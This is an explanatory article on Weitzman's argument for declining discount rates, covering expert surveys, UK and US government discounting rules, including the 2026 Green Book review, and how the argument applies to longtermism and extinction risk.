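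Collecting more opinions does not resolve an ethical disagreement, so the full spread of answers remains relevant. Forecasts are more like repeated measurements of one unknown quantity. Their errors partly cancel, so the average of many forecasts is more reliable than any one of them. Weitzman's formula uses the full spread of 3 percentage points, as if one economist picked at random were right and all the others wrong. Freeman and Groom found that the discount rate falls much more slowly if the answers are forecasts.

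In the extreme case where all 2,160 answers are independent, unbiased forecasts, their average has a standard error of only 0.06 percentage points. Weitzman's formula then gives a rate of 3.99% in year 200, so the rate barely falls. But economists read the same journals and study the same history, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.25, the standard error of the average cannot go below 1.5 percentage points, however many economists answer. The formula then gives 2.6% in year 100 and 1.9% in year 200, about halfway between a flat rate and Weitzman's schedule.

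The objection undermines the use of expert disagreement as a measure of uncertainty about the rate, so that uncertainty has to be estimated in some other way. Forecasters can all agree and still be wrong, and their agreement would not make growth over the next two centuries any more predictable.

Weitzman's single question could not separate ethics from forecasts, so Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked more than 200 experts on discounting about each component of the rate separately. The questions concerned horizons of more than a century. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Growth forecasts averaged 1.7%. The median recommended discount rate was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. Most recommended a different rate from the one the Ramsey rule would give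 using their own answers, which suggests that they also considered other factors.

The mean recommendation was about 2.3%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. In Weitzman's formula, those figures give rates of about 1.1% in year 100 and 0.7% in year 200, almost the same as those from his own survey. But the rate starts much lower, so the far future gains less from its fall. Experts who disagree about the best rate may also accept a compromise, as most of those surveyed did, so the spread of their first choices is a poor guide to how far a government's rate should fall.

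### The United Kingdom

The Treasury introduced falling discount rates in 2003 in the Green Book, its manual for assessing public spending, and many other governments followed. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury published on 30 June 2026, explains how the Green Book's starting rate of 3.5% was calculated. The rate is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk (called L), and growth multiplied by η, the measure of how fast extra consumption loses value. Growth was set at 2%, the UK average between 1949 and 1999, and η at 1.

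None of those components depends on Weitzman's argument, but the drops in the rate after year 30 do, because the 2003 manual justified them by uncertainty about the future. The size of the drops came from models fitted to historical US interest rates. Each rate in the table applies only to the years in its own row.

| Years from now | Schedule introduced in 2003 | Freeman and Groom, standard projects | Freeman and Groom, social insurance projects |
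|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% | no set rate | no set rate |
| 201–300 | 1.5% | no set rate | no set rate |
| Over 300 | 1.0% | no set rate | no set rate |

A benefit of £1 million in year 125 is worth £27,400 today on the 2003 schedule and £44,600 on the one that Freeman and Groom recommend for standard projects. If the rate stayed constant after year 30, the benefit would be worth £13,600 and £24,900 respectively. The falling rate therefore roughly doubles the value on the 2003 schedule and raises it by about 80% on the recommended one.

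Freeman and Groom call the theoretical case for falling rates robust, but their evidence supports a smaller fall than the Green Book had. They used UK consumption between 1830 and 2025 instead of American interest rates. If the economy keeps following the same statistical pattern, growth in that record is not variable or persistent enough to lower the rate much. The rate declines strongly only when they allow for doubt about which pattern future growth will follow, which they call structural uncertainty. This takes 0.75 points off the rate over a hundred years, with little further decline after that. Weitzman's survey formula takes off about 2.8 points over the same hundred years.

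Their model starts from consumption, so it avoids the fault that Gollier found in gamma discounting, which ignores how rich people will be when each rate applies. A rough check with Gollier's gradual-learning formula, with η at 1.25, suggests that the 0.75 points correspond to being unsure of long-run average growth by about 0.7 percentage points either way. That seems modest for a forecast a century ahead.

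Some of the support for a falling discount rate may have little to do with uncertainty. Many of the people Freeman and Groom surveyed expect consumption growth to decline from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. If everyone were certain of that, the Ramsey rule alone would lower the rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. Freeman and Groom treat such persistently low growth as one possible state among several, but a planner who expected it would choose nearly the same schedule of rates without Weitzman's argument.

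Beyond 125 years, they recommend replacing standard rates with a direct analysis of how the project affects people's welfare. Errors in the rate compound, so an error of half a percentage point changes the present value of a benefit 300 years away by a factor of about 4.5, and nobody can estimate the rate that precisely. They also recommend that officials stop repeating the calculation for very long projects with pure time preference set to zero. Officials would publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people could debate fairness between generations separately.

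#### The catastrophic-risk term

Under the earlier guidance, L covered the risk of human extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% figure but use it to account for *systematic risk*, the tendency of a typical public project to yield higher returns when the economy is doing well and people need the money less. They leave individual mortality out of the rate, and would count obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits.

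The 1% rate is a compromise. A welfare model that includes rare economic disasters supports about 0.5%, financial market returns suggest 1.9%, and the experts surveyed favoured something close to 1%. Freeman and Groom reject the older view that governments can ignore such risk because they spread it over so many projects.

Some projects pay off mainly when society is in serious trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic or measures against the largest terrorist attacks. For these, L becomes -0.5%. A benefit of £1 million in year 125 is then worth £281,000 today, over six times its value in a standard project. The value is higher because the project's payoff is linked to the state of the world, a link Weitzman set aside.

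Disasters also affect the starting rate for every project. Freeman and Groom raise η to 1.25 and lower expected growth to 1.5%, and the two changes nearly cancel. They then subtract half a point because the chance of a severe slump is a reason to save more. This gives 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with yields on inflation-linked government bonds and other evidence. Adding L brings the total to 3%. Almost all of the reduction from 3.5% therefore comes from the allowance for disasters. This allowance relies on prudence, as Gollier's argument did, and applies from the first year.

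#### The government's response

According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), the Treasury wanted a review of the discount rate mainly to find out whether 3.5% undervalued the long-term benefits of large, transformational investments. The wider reform of the Green Book followed complaints that it held back investment outside London and the south-east of England.

On 4 September 2026, the Treasury announced that it would cut the rate to 3% and respond in full at the Budget on 28 October (Parashuraman, Reuters). Ministers then accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They also promised to review the rate every five years. This fits the idea that falling rates reflect what we do not yet know, since later officials can adjust the schedule as they learn more about growth.

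### The United States

American policy moved towards Weitzman's position in 2023 and back in 2025. The Office of Management and Budget sets the rules in two documents, Circular A-4 for the analysis of regulations and Circular A-94 for federal spending programmes.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 told agencies to use constant rates of 3% and 7%. For effects on future generations, it allowed but did not require an additional calculation at a lower rate above zero. One reason was ethical, that people today should perhaps not discount the well-being of those not yet born as they discount their own. The other was that uncertainty about the rate grows over time, and the circular cited Weitzman's conclusion that the far future should be discounted at the lowest rate that has a substantial probability.

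The revised circulars of 9 November 2023 made a falling discount rate part of the standard method. The starting rate of 2% came from the yields on US government bonds over the previous thirty years, not from Weitzman's argument. After a little over half a century, the rate fell in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, reaching roughly 1% about 150 years out, to account for persistent uncertainty about future interest rates. The schedule began to fall later than the British one of 2003, but it gave much more weight than the British schedule to benefits within the next century or two because it started so low.

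Neither document lasted long. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on deregulation that directed the Office to revoke the new Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 version. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, the Office's director, Russell Vought (2025), revoked the new Circular A-94 with immediate effect on 8 April 2025 and reinstated the 1992 version.

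The 1992 circular uses a constant 7% as its main rate, based on the pre-tax return on private investment. At that rate, $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $1,150 today, compared with $138,000 at a constant 2%. Most of that gap comes from the choice between the return on private capital and the yield on government bonds. Over a century, that choice matters far more than the small fall in the rate due to uncertainty about it.

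## Using the argument to value humanity's long-term future

Governments apply falling discount rates to benefits decades or centuries away, and some philosophers apply Weitzman's reasoning to a far longer period. *Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. This view is more plausible the longer we can expect humanity to last, which depends on the *extinction rate*, the probability per year or century that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far.

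### Discounting only for extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the longtermist version of the argument in an appendix to his book *The Precipice* (2020). He starts from the Ramsey rule and drops pure time preference, which he says in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* philosophers almost uniformly reject as an unfair bias towards the present. He also drops the growth term, because humanity's survival, unlike a sum of money, does not matter less to richer people. The only remaining reason to discount is the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit.

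Nobody knows the extinction rate for distant centuries, so Ord treats it the way Weitzman treated the return on capital. If we average over all the worlds we find plausible, we should discount the far future almost as if we lived in the safest of them.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Suppose, then, that the rate is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%.

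| Years from now | Chance of survival, averaged over both rates | Chance of survival at the average rate (0.055%) | Probability that the rate is 0.01%, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% | 58% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 31% | 6% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.4% | 99.99% |

The last column is the weight that Weitzman's formula gives to the low-rate scenario. Here, it is the probability that the risk is low, given that people have survived that long. If people are still alive in 5,000 years, that will be strong evidence that the risk was low all along. Humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, compared with about 1,800 at the average rate.

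Gollier's opposite result does not arise for survival chances. If there were 2,000 civilisations like ours, with half facing each extinction rate, about 368 of the safer thousand would remain after 10,000 years and probably none of the others, so about 18% would survive. Gollier's formula averages the reciprocals of the two survival chances and inverts the result. This would give 0.009%, which is not the probability of any outcome. The dispute about money arose because a dollar can be worth more in one scenario than in another, but a life today counts as one life whichever extinction rate is true. Using the average survival chance to value the future assumes that a surviving humanity would be equally well off in both scenarios. If it would not, we need to multiply the survival chance by the value of survival in each scenario before averaging.

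### How safe the future could become

*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates humanity's expected future at another 8,200 years. It argues that extinction risk will persist because old threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous technologies become easier to obtain. If so, longtermists give extinction risk too much priority over causes such as global health.

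A reply posted beneath the essay cites Weitzman's paper and argues that a civilisation that survives the next few centuries could become extremely safe. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop pathogens, settlements in space could survive local disasters, and AI systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. The reply suggests a remaining risk of around one in a million per century. A civilisation facing that risk would last 100 million years on average, so even a 1% chance of reaching such a state adds a million years to humanity's expected future. The chance would have to be below about one in 12,000 to add less than 8,200 years.

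Rendall gives further reasons to doubt a constant rate. Asteroids and nuclear war threaten us every year, but humanity may have to survive the development of superintelligent AI only once. Other suspected threats may not exist, in which case waiting longer does not make them more likely to kill us. Rendall puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. Asked why, he called this a subjective judgement, though he felt fairly confident that 0.5% would be too low.

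### Why a long future is not enough

The strength of the case for longtermism also depends on how much we can change. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, suspects that people who want to deny longtermism will do better by appealing to facts about the world than by revising their ethics. The philosopher David Thorstad appeals to such facts in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts expected value and gives future people full weight, but finds that reducing extinction risk may be worth surprisingly little.

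His simplest model, which comes from Ord, gives every century the same value and the same risk r. We count a century's value only if humanity survives it, so the expected future is worth

(1 - r) + (1 - r)² + (1 - r)³ + … = (1 - r)/r centuries

This is 4 centuries if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to 1/r centuries. The gain is therefore

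fr × 1/r = f centuries

Cutting the risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter by the same proportion.

Averaging over constant rates cannot change this. If the risk per century is either 20% or 0.1%, with equal probability, the expected future is about 500 centuries, almost all of it from the low-risk scenario. But the cut still adds a tenth of a century in each scenario, and therefore on average. Weitzman's argument thus raises the value of the future but not the value of this kind of action.

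Uncertainty about a constant extinction rate does matter if an action removes a fixed amount of risk. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone this century, on top of all other risks. Deflecting it gains a ten-thousandth of humanity's expected future. If the yearly extinction rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, that gain is about 200 days, compared with 66 days if we use the average of the two rates.

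The uncertainty also matters if later centuries are worth more than this one. Thorstad considers a future in which the value of a century grows in proportion to how far away it is. A one-tenth cut in risk is then worth half of the present century if the risk is 20%, but 50 times the present century if it is 0.2%. Someone who thinks the two risks equally likely should value the cut at about 25 times the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the figure is about 25,000. Thorstad doubts that such growth will last, partly because demographers expect the population to shrink. He also notes that these large values come from the low-risk scenarios, so they don't apply for someone who is confident that the risk will stay high.

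### A time of perils

Many longtermists think the risk is high now. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) this century at one in six. To believe both that risk is this high and that the future is very valuable, they need to assume that the present danger will pass before long and leave humanity lastingly safe. Thorstad calls this assumption the *time of perils* hypothesis.

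Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is now worth 1,000 centuries. The gain is 20 centuries. If there is only a 10% chance that the risk will fall like this, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the gain is

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09 centuries

This is about 21 times the gain when the risk is sure to stay at 20%, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely scenario. So Weitzman's reasoning does help longtermists, as long as the uncertainty is about whether the risk will fall.

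Thorstad's general formula shows how much depends on when it falls. If the high risk r lasts N centuries and the later risk is q, the gain from the cut is

f[1 - (1 - r)ᴺ] + fr(1 - r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 - q)/q

The table applies it to the same cut of a tenth, with r at 20%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if risk is sure to fall to 0.1% | Gain with a 10% chance of a fall to 0.1% | Gain with a 10% chance of a fall to 0.01% |
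|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 centuries | 2.1 | 20 |
| 2 centuries | 16 | 1.7 | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the dangerous period is long, most of the gain disappears, because humanity will probably not reach safety whatever we do this century. The table also shows that making safety ten times less likely makes almost no difference if the safety is ten times greater.

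Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall, and finds all of them weak:

- Humanity may become wiser. But even if all countries acted as one, he argues, reducing the risk would become at most twenty times more important to any country that already contains at least 5% of the world's population.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which this eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also direct one at Earth.
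- People may settle other planets. That would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts those at only one in 10,000 this century. Settlements within the solar system would offer much less protection from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

Thorstad leaves aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI might itself manage the other risks. This is one of Rendall's main reasons for his 5% or 10%, so their disagreement is partly about this argument.

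Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to assume that humanity will become safer, but they don't show that the probability is negligible, and even a small probability affects the answer. In the one-century example, the chance of risk falling to 0.1% would have to be below about 0.5% to contribute less than the tenth of a century we gain anyway. It is hard to be that confident that risk won't fall this far in the next thousand years, let alone the next hundred thousand. But the probability that matters is that risk falls soon, falls at least a hundredfold or so, and stays low. Someone could reasonably give a 30% chance to humanity becoming safer but only 2% to all of these conditions being met.

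A gain of 2.1 centuries is also not enough to decide how to spend a limited sum of money. Removing a tenth of all extinction risk would be an enormous achievement, and a single donor can expect to remove only a minute fraction of the risk. Whether doing so is better than helping people now depends on the cost of each.

### Relying on tiny probabilities

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney makes that comparison for $1 million, which buys 10,000 years of healthy life if spent on people in the near future. Tarsney's deliberately cautious estimate is that spending the money on preventing extinction instead raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. To get this figure, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity's working time for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, then multiplies that increase by the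 share of the time that $1 million buys.

The benefits of even a successful effort may not last for ever, because a later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway, or another intelligent species could have taken our place if we had died out. Tarsney discounts the benefits by the combined yearly rate of these events. If humanity spreads through the galaxy, preventing extinction is the better use of the money as long as that rate is below about one in 7,400. If humanity stays in the solar system, the rate must be below about one in 80 million.

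These thresholds look demanding, but Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the yearly rate is one in a million or lower. These chances alone make preventing extinction worth at least 47 times as much as the near-term option. Tarsney notes that when the rate is uncertain, the discount factor for late dates approaches the one for the lowest possible rate. This is the same effect as in Weitzman's proof.

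Almost all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million scenario, and even in that scenario the money has only a tiny chance of making the difference. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what we do. Tarsney estimates that the case for longtermism could depend on a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though more optimistic assumptions would raise this to 10⁻⁸ or more. There is no agreed way to ignore such probabilities without also abandoning expected value in ordinary cases.

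Rendall argues that longtermists don't have to rely on tiny probabilities, since a 5% or 10% chance of lasting safety is not tiny. But the value of a particular donation also depends on the chance that it prevents extinction, which remains tiny even if humanity is certain to be safe afterwards.

### Uncertainty about ethics

Ord sets pure time preference to zero, but someone who is unsure about this might average over ethical views as well as extinction rates. Greaves observes that Weitzman's 1998 argument is general enough to allow this, and that he does it fairly explicitly in his 2001 survey. She knew of no detailed study of the approach in the discounting literature. In a 2014 article, Arrow and colleagues held that ethical and factual uncertainty require different treatment. According to Greaves, they gave no argument for this and proposed no alternative. Some philosophers think we should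 simply act on the ethical view we find most likely, or that our uncertainty about ethics is irrelevant to what we ought to do.

Averaging over ethical views brings Gollier's reversal back, which is a good reason to treat the two differently. Suppose we are evenly split between no pure time preference and a rate of 1% a year, and want to know how much well-being in 500 years should count.

| What we hold fixed across the two views | Weight of well-being in year 500, relative to today |
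|---|---|
| The value of well-being today | 50% |
| The value of well-being in year 500 | 1.3% |

If well-being today counts as 1 on both views, well-being in year 500 counts as 1 on the first view and 0.0067 on the second, for an average of 0.50. If instead well-being in year 500 counts as 1 on both views, well-being today counts as 1 on the first view and 148 on the second. The average is about 75, so well-being in year 500 is worth about a seventy-fifth as much as well-being today.

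Both calculations are consistent with everything the two views imply about trade-offs between now and later. The views don't determine whether someone with a 1% rate cares less about the future than someone with a zero rate, or more about the present. For survival chances, we can settle this by counting survivors, and Gollier and Weitzman settled it for money by asking how much a dollar is worth to the people who get it. Here we have to choose a common unit for two ethical theories, and no observation can show which unit is right.

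Holding today's value fixed decides the result, though the choice may seem natural because both views then agree about the people now alive. Tarsney notes that if we make rival theories agree in ordinary small-scale choices, a theory that values the whole future can outweigh the others even when we think it is very unlikely to be true.

Some comparisons do not depend on the rate of pure time preference. Ord considers a technology that would permanently make life k times better but might first cause extinction. Taking the risk has a higher expected value if the chance of survival is above 1/k. Discounting does not change this threshold because it reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, provided that the technology does not change later extinction risks. By this standard, if life became ten times better, even an 89% chance of extinction would be worth accepting, which may make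 readers doubt the use of expected value more than discounting. Whether to accept a delay in return for greater safety still depends on the rate.

### Expected losses without limit

Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, reaches an extreme conclusion by averaging over ethical views. He estimates that pure time preference is between zero and very roughly 1% a year. He combines this range with a small chance of extreme warming and harm that grows with the square of the temperature rise. He concludes that the expected loss from climate change grows without limit as the time horizon gets longer, even if rates very close to zero are very unlikely.

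Weitzman shows that the loss, weighted by its probability, becomes arbitrarily large as pure time preference approaches zero and the climate approaches its worst case together. This does not prove that the expected loss is infinite, because a quantity can grow without bound near a single point and still have a finite average. He assumes that the probability density of the rate of pure time preference is zero at a rate of zero and rises linearly from there. The average discount factor then shrinks in proportion to 1/t², while expected harm grows only like the logarithm of t, so the total is finite.

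The loss does become infinite under a slightly different assumption, that every rate between zero and 1% is equally likely. The average discount factor then eventually shrinks only as fast as 100/t, so a constant yearly loss adds up to an infinite total. The total grows very slowly, with each tenfold extension of the horizon adding only about 230 times the yearly loss. After 10¹⁴ years, about when the last stars will burn out, it is still only about 2,800 times the yearly loss. By the same arithmetic, if every yearly extinction rate between zero and 1% is equally likely, humanity's expected future is infinite in principle, but only about 2,800 expected years of it fall before the stars burn out.

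Weitzman admits that he designed his model to produce its result, and that a cut-off, such as a horizon of 200 years, would remove the infinity. He worries that the answer would then be a very large number that depends on an arbitrary cut-off. This problem is more serious when the stakes grow over time. In Tarsney's model of space settlement, a rate of exactly zero makes preventing extinction about 10⁵⁷ times as valuable as the near-term option. Tarsney warns against taking that number seriously. But anyone who did, and who gave a zero rate even a one-in-10⁵⁰ chance, would have to choose preventing extinction because of that chance alone.
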